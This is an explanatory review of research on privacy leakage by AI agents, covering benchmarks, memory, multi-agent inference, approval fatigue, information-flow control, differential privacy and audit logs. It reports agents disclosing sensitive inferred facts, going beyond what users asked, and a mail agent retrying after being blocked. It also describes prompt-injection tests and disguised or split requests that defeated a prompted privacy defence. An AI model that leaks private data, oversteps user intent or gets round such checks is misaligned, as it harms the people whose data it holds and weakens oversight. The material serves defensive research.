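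Qiao and colleagues built each of the 1,000 synthetic tasks backwards from a sensitive conclusion. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments and placed each fragment in a tool result that also held something the task needed. Then they wrote a harmless request that required all of those results. An agent therefore has to read every fragment to complete the task, but it can always do so without stating the conclusion.

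The test runs in two stages. The model first receives the request and descriptions of six tools, and selects which ones to use. It then receives stored results from those tools and writes its answer. No tool runs live, which keeps technical failures out of the results. A model judge determines whether each answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion. A second model reviews the judge's decisions.

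### What the agents disclosed

The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. They differed little: leakage ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The combined score, called the H-score, is the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of answers without a leak:

H = 2 × 0.980 × 0.114 / (0.980 + 0.114) ≈ 0.204, or 20.4 out of 100.

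An ordinary average of the same two numbers would be 54.7. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent that constantly leaks secrets or constantly refuses to work scores poorly even if it does well on the other measure.

Leakage rose with the number of sources, from 78.7% of tasks that needed two to 93.4% of those that needed five, while task completion stayed above 97%. This suggests that the models had little difficulty combining the fragments, since difficulty should have made the five-source tasks leak less. Leakage also stayed high when the researchers removed the irrelevant tools or let the model call tools one at a time (85.5% in both cases, for two of the models).

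These runs had the models' reasoning modes switched off. With reasoning on, four of the models leaked in 81.4% of final answers, compared with 89.4% with it off. They also leaked in 82.4% of the reasoning traces that their providers made visible. Of the 4,000 pairs of trace and answer, the conclusion appeared only in the trace in 440 and only in the answer in 402. A monitor that read only the traces would have missed about one in eight of the leaking answers. The traces can also become stored personal data.

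### Prompts and training

Qiao and colleagues tested three privacy instructions, which told the model to report only what the task needed, to keep within the context of the request, or to follow privacy law. With reasoning off, the instructions raised the H-score by about 3.4 points on average, and leakage stayed above 86%. They worked better with reasoning on, when the instruction to report only what the task needed cut leakage from 81.4% to 69.8%.

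The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, using a method called TOP-Align. They trained it first on 1,500 examples of safe, complete answers, then on 1,800 pairs that each contained a safe answer and one that leaked, overshared or refused unnecessarily. On 500 new tasks, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8% and the H-score rose by 16.2 points, while the three instructions raised it by an average of 5.0 points on the same tasks. Completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse.

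Training helped more than prompting, but the trained model still leaked in nearly two-thirds of the tasks. The new tasks were also built the same way as the training material, which may have inflated the result. The comparison was run with reasoning off, when instructions are least effective, so TOP-Align's advantage over a good prompt might be smaller in a model that reasons first.

### What the synthetic tasks leave unproved

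Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that TOP-Bench does not estimate how often agents leak private information in real use. Every task was deliberately designed so that the agent could reach a sensitive conclusion, whereas many real requests may not allow one. Estimating the real rate would require a sample of actual requests and the records the agents read.

Some of the tasks also involve much less sensitive information than the expense report. In one that the paper prints in full, the agent must confirm that two support records refer to the same workflow. One record contains a code, and the other explains that the code stands for a "packet endpoint addressing signal in a network trace". GPT-5.4 confirmed the match without giving the code's meaning, but Qwen3-32B repeated the meaning, which counted as a leak. Few people would mind that disclosure as much as their manager learning about their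 job search, and the model only had to look up a code to make it. Such cases do not explain the high average leakage rate, though. In an exploratory grading by severity, the 59 tasks with the most serious potential consequences had a leakage rate of 87.9%.

Errors by the model judges are unlikely to explain it either. People who reviewed 30% of the tasks agreed with the judges on completion and leakage 90.3% of the time. Even if every disagreement were a false report of a leak, the average would still be about 79%. A more serious limitation is that the judge saw only the sensitive conclusion and the answer, so it could not consider who would read the answer. Telling users something about themselves counts the same as telling their employer, although under contextual integrity these are very different flows.

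### When several agents hold the pieces

In TOP-Bench, one agent collects all the fragments. A company might instead give its customer list, sales records and insurance claims to three separate agents, none of which can see the others' data. Someone who questions all three can still combine the answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, give the example of a customer, John. One agent reveals that a customer number belongs to John, another that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third that John has no diagnosed heart condition. The questioner can conclude that John is monitoring himself for a suspected heart problem.

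The researchers tested 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless inferences. The harmless ones matter because companies want to combine some records, for example to find duplicate insurance claims. The researchers gave the attacking agent, Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of which questions to ask which agent. The results therefore approximate the worst case, since an attacker that had to work out the plan itself would probably succeed less often.

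In the simplest defence, each defending agent reasoned step by step about its own data. In the theory-of-mind defence, it estimated what the questioner already knew and what they wanted to find out. In self-voting, one agent judged the same question several times and refused if any judgment was negative. In the collaborative defence, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply. The table gives the share of sensitive inferences blocked, then the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

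| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Collaborative | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues conclude that collaboration strikes the best balance because it produced the highest average of the two rates, 79.8% with Gemini. But self-voting had a slightly higher average with Qwen, and theory of mind did with GPT-5. The average is also lenient, since agents that refused every question would score 50%, the same as Qwen scored with step-by-step reasoning. On a stricter measure, which requires agents to both block a sensitive inference and allow its harmless counterpart, the best result was 61.8%.

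All three stronger defences relied on a list of sensitive combinations that the researchers supplied in advance. A company would have to write that list itself and foresee the inferences it wanted to prevent. The shared history also creates a risk that the experiment did not measure, because it stores the answers that could reveal the secret in one place.

*MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies how research agents that work with private documents and the web can leak information through their search queries. Each query may look innocent, but an observer who sees the whole series can piece together what the private documents contain without asking the agent any questions. The paper reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, can teach agents to respect privacy constraints while also improving their research.

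### When memory holds the pieces

An assistant with long-term memory can accumulate personal facts over months and use any of them in a later task. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal attributes and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled which attributes each task required and which would be inappropriate to share. The researchers kept only the labels that were the same under three simulated attitudes to privacy, from strict to relaxed.

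An attribute counted as violated if the model ever revealed it in a task where it should have stayed private. For GPT-5, the share of attributes violated rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times. In one example, a message to emergency room staff mentioned a withheld work bonus of $3,500.

Part of this rise is accumulation, as in PrivacyFlow's sequences of tasks. A measure of everything leaked so far can rise but never fall, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The cumulative figure is still the relevant one for the user, who cannot take back an earlier disclosure. The model also leaked different attributes when the same prompt was repeated, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

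Models often leaked less because they shared less of everything. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but shared only 43.9% of the information its tasks required, while Qwen3-32B shared 57.6% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. Stricter privacy prompts produced the same trade-off in GPT-5. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the dataset because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and the public release lacks a large part of the labels.

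CIMemories tests how disclosures accumulate, but each sensitive fact is already in memory in plain words. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests facts that emerge only when records are combined. In its example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a directory entry showing that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling.

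Across 288 such cases and six memory systems, the model Qwen3.5-9B disclosed the full fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it received the complete past conversations instead of selected memories, the rate was 22.9%. These rates are far lower than those in TOP-Bench, partly because this test is stricter and required the answer to link the right person to the service, place and date in at least two of three attempts. The model also had an instruction not to volunteer private facts.

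Another experiment supports the idea that links between records matter as much as their contents. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that records had in common with unrelated labels, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A scanner searching for sensitive values would have found the same values before and after the change. Relabeling also made answers to some tasks less helpful, because an assistant needs many of the same links to do its work.

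Newer results raise the question of whether memory is useful enough to justify its privacy risks. *HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks and counted the answers that were both helpful and free of leaks. An assistant with no memory scored 33.2%, while the five arrangements with ordinary memory scored 22.8% to 30.9%. Only a system with a rule to recall information when the task needed it beat the assistant without memory, scoring 46.0%, and it still leaked in 31.8% of tasks.

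Training can shift these rates in either direction. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to respect context had a CIMemories violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained version. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories to share.

### Is the inference itself a harm?

An agent infers a private fact when it works the fact out from other information, and discloses it when someone else can learn it from what the agent does. Either can happen without the other. An assistant might recognise the job search and leave it out of the expense report. Or it might copy the lunch, the contact card and the search into the report without drawing any conclusion, and the manager could then infer the job search from them.

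One argument for treating the inference as a harm is that it creates a sensitive record where none existed. Once the conclusion is stored in a trace or a memory, a breach or a later task can spread it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) adopts this view by measuring privacy loss as the share of a user's attributes that someone could correctly infer from the agent's accumulated record. The inference may also be false, as it was for 19 of the 83 employees in the invented example, and people can't correct a conclusion they have never seen.

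An agent can also reveal what it has inferred by acting on it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, describe an assistant that keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet, which lets an outsider guess what it has stored. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that an observer could sometimes detect that a memory was in the model's prompt even though the text never mentioned it.

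Inference often protects the user, which is one argument against banning it. An assistant that cannot recognise signs of a job search may include them in a report, and the theory-of-mind defence works by estimating what a questioner could deduce. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a visible trace may not show everything a model has inferred. In TOP-Bench, 402 answers stated a conclusion that was absent from the trace.

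*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) attributes the harm to the whole chain of events. In its example, a person tells a friend something in confidence. The friend mentions it at dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation may be acceptable, but the information has moved from a confidential setting to one where it can hurt the person. On this account, an inference that goes no further is at most one event in such a chain.

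*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) offers a more workable test. An inference becomes a privacy matter when it is sensitive and goes beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, especially if the system keeps it, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the user. The test emphasizes what happens after the inference, which developers can control and auditors can at least partly observe. Under this test, the assistant could notice the job search long enough to leave it out of the expense report, but saving the conclusion for later would count against the assistant.

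## How can an agent's use of data be limited without a person approving each step?

Many agents ask for approval before they act, but recent studies show that people rarely read the requests closely enough to be protected by them. An employee who read each of the office assistant's requests carefully could in principle stop it from opening the wrong record or sending the wrong fact.

### Why approval at every step fails

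Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

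Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while a second model doing the same checks blocked 89%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its users, and real users may do better because developers working on their own projects have more to lose than paid testers. But the testers' lower stakes would not explain why the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

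Many people switch approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

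Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, and 21% did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, so it is weak evidence that people trust an agent.

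*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people block more overreach when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and people who decided only on actions a model escalated blocked 53.9%. Those who had written rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 39.6%.

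The rules did so little because participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. One overreaching action, reading recent bank transactions, went ahead for 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action (35%) and 17 of the 35 rule-writers (49%), including two whose rules allowed it automatically. The escalating model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so the failures in that group came from people approving actions they had been correctly asked about. Participants may have been more relaxed because no real accounts were at stake.

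Companies have started to use a model instead of a person to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code asked for approval by default until August 2026, when Anthropic switched new sessions on most of its subscription plans to auto mode. In this mode, a second model blocks actions that look destructive or that send data outside the user's environment. But in the design that Anthropic described, the second model doesn't check the agent's file reads and searches. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific workflows, also lets its agents read without approval. Such designs guard against damage, which reading a file doesn't cause. If the employee's bank statements were files on a computer, such an agent could open all of them without a check, and the contents would stay in its prompt.

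### Permissions that fit the task

Permissions set before a run begins limit what the agent can read, so the limits do not depend on anyone paying attention during the run. For the Lisbon report, the office assistant could receive access to one card's transactions and the calendar for the four days of the trip, and permission to email one address in finance. It would not see the clinic appointment, which is on the day after the flight home, but it would still see the pharmacy payment, because the employee made it during the trip.

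The access should also expire. If it ends when the report goes out, a later session cannot use it, whether by mistake or because someone has taken control of the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex already distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Research systems narrow permissions further. Yan describes Progent, which writes rules about each tool and the values passed to it, and Conleash, which reuses an earlier approval only within set limits. Both define permissions in technical terms that suit developers better than an employee filing expenses.

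Purpose-based access control grants each permission for a specific purpose. Lahjouji and Colaco trace the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which store the purpose and the person's consent with the data and check both at each request. Some data warehouses now automatically generate masked versions of their tables, so that each user sees only what the declared purpose allows. With an agent, the surrounding software would need to set the purpose from the user's request, because a model that could declare its own purpose could pick one that gave it access to the records it was looking for.

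In AirGapAgent, an earlier design, a separate component passed the agent only the user data relevant to the task, so an outsider could not persuade the agent to reveal the rest. GapLeak's submission check applies a similar filter at the end of the run. A filter at the start gives stronger protection because the agent never reads the withheld data, but it has to select the relevant data before anyone knows what the task will require.

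Permissions also do not restrict what an agent does within the access they grant. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw agents do more than the participants had asked, though the agents stayed inside the folders that had been opened to them. If an agent is allowed to read a record, permissions do not stop it from sending that record to someone who is not allowed to read it.

### Labels that follow the data

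Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that works this way (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). A confidentiality label lists who may read an item. An integrity label marks the item as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it.

When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions of every input. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only people who may read both documents may read a summary of the two:

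{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Before a tool sends data out, ordinary software compares the recipients with those permitted by the data's label and stops the call if any recipient is not listed. The model has no part in this check, so no wording in the prompt can change the outcome.

Suppose the employee's company applies this method to the Lisbon report. It decides that the employee and finance may both read the request, calendar entries about work trips, travel receipts, and bank payments to hotels, taxis and restaurants. Only the employee may read the rest of the calendar and the bank account.

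| Step | Who may read the data | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Employee and finance | Passes it to the planning model as trusted text |
| 2. Calendar search | Trip: employee and finance. Clinic appointment: employee | Shows the model the trip, and a placeholder instead of the appointment |
| 3. Receipts in the mailbox | Employee and finance | Hides the text behind placeholders, because outsiders wrote it, and has an isolated model without tools extract the amounts |
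| 4. Card payments | Hotel, taxis, restaurant: employee and finance. Pharmacy: employee | Shows the travel payments and hides the pharmacy payment |
| 5. Report | Employee and finance | Inserts the extracted amounts, which the planning model has not read |
| 6. Email | Employee and finance | Finds finance on the label and sends the report |

If the model had attached the whole bank statement, the label would have been {employee, finance} ∩ {employee} = {employee}, and the software would have stopped the email. A forged receipt could still put a false amount in the report, but it could not redirect the email, because the planning model never reads the receipt.

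The placeholders keep the system usable. If the software had shown the model the clinic appointment in step 2, everything the model wrote afterwards would have carried the label {employee}, so even a report containing only the hotel bill could not have gone to finance.

### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

CaMeL, another 2025 system, also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. A malicious email can change a value, such as the text of a summary, but cannot add a step to the program.

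According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, while a FIDES agent can open a placeholder and plan around its contents, but then faces tighter limits on what it may do next. An agent told to complete today's tasks from a to-do list needs this option because it cannot plan the work before reading the list.

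Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that protected data cannot flow directly to anyone the policy excludes. The proof does not cover what people can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if an assistant chooses between two prepared messages based on what it found in the calendar, the recipient can learn something about the calendar even though neither message contains anything from it. A stricter guarantee would cover such cases, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because an agent that had read anything secret could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders.

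CaMeL has similar gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that untrusted data can influence which branch of a plan runs, and that the interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes a formally verified interpreter instead, and finds that some kinds of task are possible only if developers relax the rules.

The protection also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With policy checks on, none of the planted instructions succeeded in a way that broke the policy, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when nobody attacked it.

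| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four areas, an unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks, an agent with the checks alone completes 42%, and FIDES completes 50%. FIDES thus recovers some of the tasks lost to the checks. A better model narrows the remaining gap, as when OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES' travel score from 41% to 68%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for systems of this kind, including CaMeL, at up to 30%, somewhat less than the GPT-4o averages imply.

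Kolluri and colleagues also argue that such comparisons are unfair because the unprotected agent's high score assumes that a person approved every consequential action, while the protected agent gets no human help. They propose counting how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. By this measure, basic information-flow control reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policy into account when it plans and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

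Part of the gain comes from asking the user about the source of instructions instead of each action. If an email lists ten things to do, Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email, where another agent would need approval for each action. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. The agent must still ask each time it needs an exception for private data.

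### Do these systems protect privacy?

The AgentDojo results provide little direct evidence about privacy, because they measure whether an attacker can take control of the agent. The policies also focus on such attacks. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the recipients are allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it before seeing any untrusted text. The second condition assumes that an agent nobody has manipulated sends only what its user intends, but the agents in GapLeak and TOP-Bench disclosed private data without any planted instructions. A company concerned about privacy would therefore have to check the recipients every time the agent sends data. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used placeholders only for untrusted text, so they did not test using them to hide private records the way steps 2 and 4 of the Lisbon example do.

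*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested privacy more directly. Its system, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner, and software intercepts every attempt to write or share data. A separate model, which does not see the agent's conversation, then compares the proposed output with the protected records to catch paraphrases. Outsiders who tried to extract private facts obtained between 0% and 3.3% of them. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. That is a much smaller loss than in the FIDES tests, although the tasks differ. FlowSeal still relies on a model to recognise paraphrases, so its protection depends on that model's accuracy.

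### Labels that spread, and who writes the policy

The most common objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the agent can send nothing. A language model processes its whole prompt at once, and the software cannot determine which parts influenced a sentence, so it has to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an end state in which every piece of data is labelled "everything". It suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

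*Sightline* (2026) tries to measure which inputs reached an output, so that the software can drop the labels from the others. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with; the next best removed 38.3% and the other six at most 15.7%. Such a method will occasionally remove a label that should have stayed, so a company that adopts it accepts some risk of a leak in return for an agent that can do more work.

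Somebody also has to write the policy, and even sensible defaults can be wrong. Costa and colleagues suggest that only an email's sender and recipients be allowed to read it. Under that rule, only the hotel and the employee could read the hotel's receipt, so the assistant could not send it to finance. The company would need a separate rule for travel receipts, and probably another for conference fees.

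Yan's results suggest that users will not write the policy themselves, since most chose to be asked again later. A model might do some of the work. Yan had one sort tools into categories such as sending and deleting, so that a user's rule could cover every tool in a category. The model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. An employer is better placed to write the policy, because it already has rules about what its finance department may see and can apply them to everyone. People who use a personal assistant at home have no employer to do this, and will mostly depend on the developer's defaults.

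### Models that judge the context

Since no policy can list every proper flow of data, developers also prompt or train models to judge whether a disclosure fits its context. Training reduced leaks on both CIMemories and TOP-Bench, but TOP-Align's trained model still leaked in most of its test tasks. According to Shim and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, found that models could state a privacy norm when asked and then break it when using tools.

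Shim and colleagues also show that a model's prompted judgment can be fragile when someone tries to defeat it. They tested a defence that instructs the model to respond to any request for information by checking the sender's identity, asking the person concerned for consent, and waiting for the answer. Its developers had refined it against simulated attackers, and under those attacks the model leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items. When Shim and colleagues disguised the requests as ordinary collaborative work, or split the request and the disclosure between different channels, leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%.

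The procedure was sound, but it started only if the model detected a request for information. The attacker wrote part of the text the model had to interpret, and so could prevent that detection. FlowSeal avoids this problem because its software checks every attempt to share data, however the model interprets the situation. Shim and colleagues designed both the new attacks and the defence that withstood them, so tests by other researchers would make the comparison more convincing.

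Models also misjudge context when nobody is trying to deceive them. In Anthropic's test of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's checking model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work is not consent to every irreversible way of doing it. A model's judgment is useful for cases that the rules do not cover, but permissions and labels should limit the harm when that judgment is wrong.

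### Differential privacy for statistics

Data needs a different kind of protection when agents use it to answer questions about groups of people. Suppose a manager's agent asks a personnel database how many employees took medical leave last year and gets the answer 213. It then asks for the same count without Ana and gets 212. Both answers are statistics about a large group, but together they reveal that Ana took medical leave.

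Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let M be the method that produces the answer. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect the result. If ε is 0.1, no answer is more than about 1.11 times as likely with Ana's record as without it. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε.

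Each answer reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. An organisation therefore sets a total, called the privacy budget, and divides it among the queries. The table shows the effect a budget of 1 would have on counts like the one above.

| Queries in the session | ε for each query | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

An error of 10 is tolerable in a count of 213, but an error of 100 makes the count useless. If the database instead used ε = 1 for every query, all the answers would stay accurate, but after ten queries the limit on what they reveal together would be a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is too loose to protect anyone.

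Privacy budgets are awkward for agents because agents decide for themselves how many queries to run. An analyst might ask three questions, while an agent exploring the same data might ask hundreds. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, how to account for the budget over a whole session is an open problem. One partial remedy is to state how accurate the answer must be and use only as much of the budget as that accuracy requires.

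Differential privacy is no help with the expense report. The report concerns one person, and finance needs the exact price of the hotel.

### Does information-flow control stop compositional leakage?

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism that addresses both compositional leakage and inference across sessions, and they recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced measure. In their own comparison, though, they also rate differential privacy, data transformations and human oversight as giving at least partial protection against both. The rating for information-flow control also rests largely on how the method works, since the main tests of FIDES measured attacks, not leakage from combining harmless records.

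The recommendation holds in the earlier example, where four records together revealed an employee's job search in an expense report for a manager. Suppose only the employee may read one of those records, the search history. Any text the model writes after reading it then carries the same restriction, so the software will not send that text to the manager. This works even if nobody foresaw that the four records would reveal a job search, which is an advantage over a filter that looks for known secrets.

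Now suppose the manager may read all four records. The combined label still includes the manager, so the software sends the report. The combined label is only as strict as the records' own labels require, but a conclusion drawn from the records together may be more sensitive than any one of them. TOP-Bench consists of such cases, in which no single record supports the sensitive conclusion. To block them, a company would need rules about combinations, such as one that keeps contacts and search history out of the same message. CaMeL records the sources of each value, so it could enforce such a rule, but someone would have to think of the combination first. Patil and colleagues' defences against leaks between several agents also depended on a list of such combinations.

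Labels help across sessions only if the agent's memory stores them with the facts. A clinic appointment saved in June would then still be off limits to finance in September. But the software checks one message at a time, so a recipient could still combine a message it properly allowed in June with another it properly allowed in September. The software could check each new message against a record of everything the recipient has received, but that record would be another store of private data. Removing stored data is harder still. Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes data once an agent has written it to memory.

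## What must an audit trail record when nobody watched the run?

Permissions, labels and approvals all let some disclosures through, so someone will eventually have to work out from the records what an agent did. A case from *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, shows what this requires. In it, a company's agent sends an email, and the recipient complains that it disclosed too much.

Suppose the company is an online shop, and an employee asks its support agent to arrange a second delivery of a parcel. The agent looks up the customer, checks the parcel's status with the courier, and passes a draft message to a second agent that handles email. The email to the courier's depot gives the address and a new date, but also mentions that the customer is in hospital until Thursday, a detail from the notes in the customer's record. Under the shop's rules, an employee must approve any message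 containing customer notes before it goes to another company.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the outcome of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each part covers one question and depends on a different property of the record. The table gives the verdict for the shop, assuming its record is complete.

| Part | Auditor's question | Answer in the shop's case | Property the record needs |
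|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The mail agent sent the hospital detail to the depot | Action recoverability |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | On a second attempt, after the software blocked the first | Lifecycle coverage |
| ν, the ruling | Did it break a stated rule? | No, because an employee approved the text | Policy checkability |
| r, responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The employee, the support agent and the mail agent, in that order | Responsibility attribution |
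| σ, integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Yes, if signatures protect it from later changes | Evidence integrity |

The agents kept the rule, but an employee approved a message containing something the depot did not need to know. With a poorer record, the shop might have blamed the software and left its approval procedure unchanged.

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways, because a log can include every action and still lack the details needed to reconstruct them. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of necessary details that the log records for those actions. Suppose the agents took four relevant actions and an auditor needs five details to reconstruct each one, including the name of the tool used. A log that records only the tool's name for each action would have 100% coverage and 20% fidelity.

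Lifecycle coverage means recording what happened around an action, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In the shop's case, the mail agent first tried to attach the whole customer record, and the software blocked it. The agent then shortened the message and tried again. If the log omits the block, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around a rule.

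Nian and colleagues consider all five properties necessary because each can fail independently. They don't formally prove that the five are enough, or explain what threshold a company should set for each. A shop and a hospital would presumably choose different thresholds, but nobody has yet worked out how to set them.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

When an auditor checks a rule against a log, there are three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log cannot settle the question. Let F be the set of fields the rule depends on, and R the set of fields the log preserves across all the relevant steps. The rule is decidable only if

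F ⊆ R

For the shop's rule, F = {recipient, data sent, approval}. If the logging software has no approval field, the condition fails, and adding entries doesn't help because they all lack that field. If the shop had 20 rules and six of them depended on approval, an auditor could check at most 14 of them (70%).

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule, which is stricter than an auditor would be in practice. If the email had contained no customer notes, the auditor could have cleared it without knowing whether anyone approved it. The missing field matters when an email did contain notes, but those are the emails people complain about.

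An empty approval field could mean that nobody approved the message or that the software failed to record the approval. A well-designed log would therefore contain an explicit entry such as "no approval requested" and mark the start and end of each phase so that gaps are visible.

This analysis covers only rules that software can check mechanically. Rules against compositional leakage, or against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, require judgment. A good record gives a person the information to make that judgment, but Nian and colleagues leave open which such rules software could ever decide.

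### A sample record for one tool call

The record below describes the mail agent's second attempt. The right-hand column shows what the auditor could not establish without each field.

| Field | Sample entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Arrange redelivery of order 5512 | Did the email use more data than the task needed? |
| Data source | Customer record 8841 (address, notes); courier's parcel status | Where did the hospital detail come from, and could the agent use it? |
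| Arguments | Recipient: courier's depot. Text: the full message | What did the agent disclose, and to whom? |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message at 14:32 | Did the email go out? |
| Policy decision | Rule 12, version 3: contains customer notes, hold for approval | Did the software apply the rule, and which version? |
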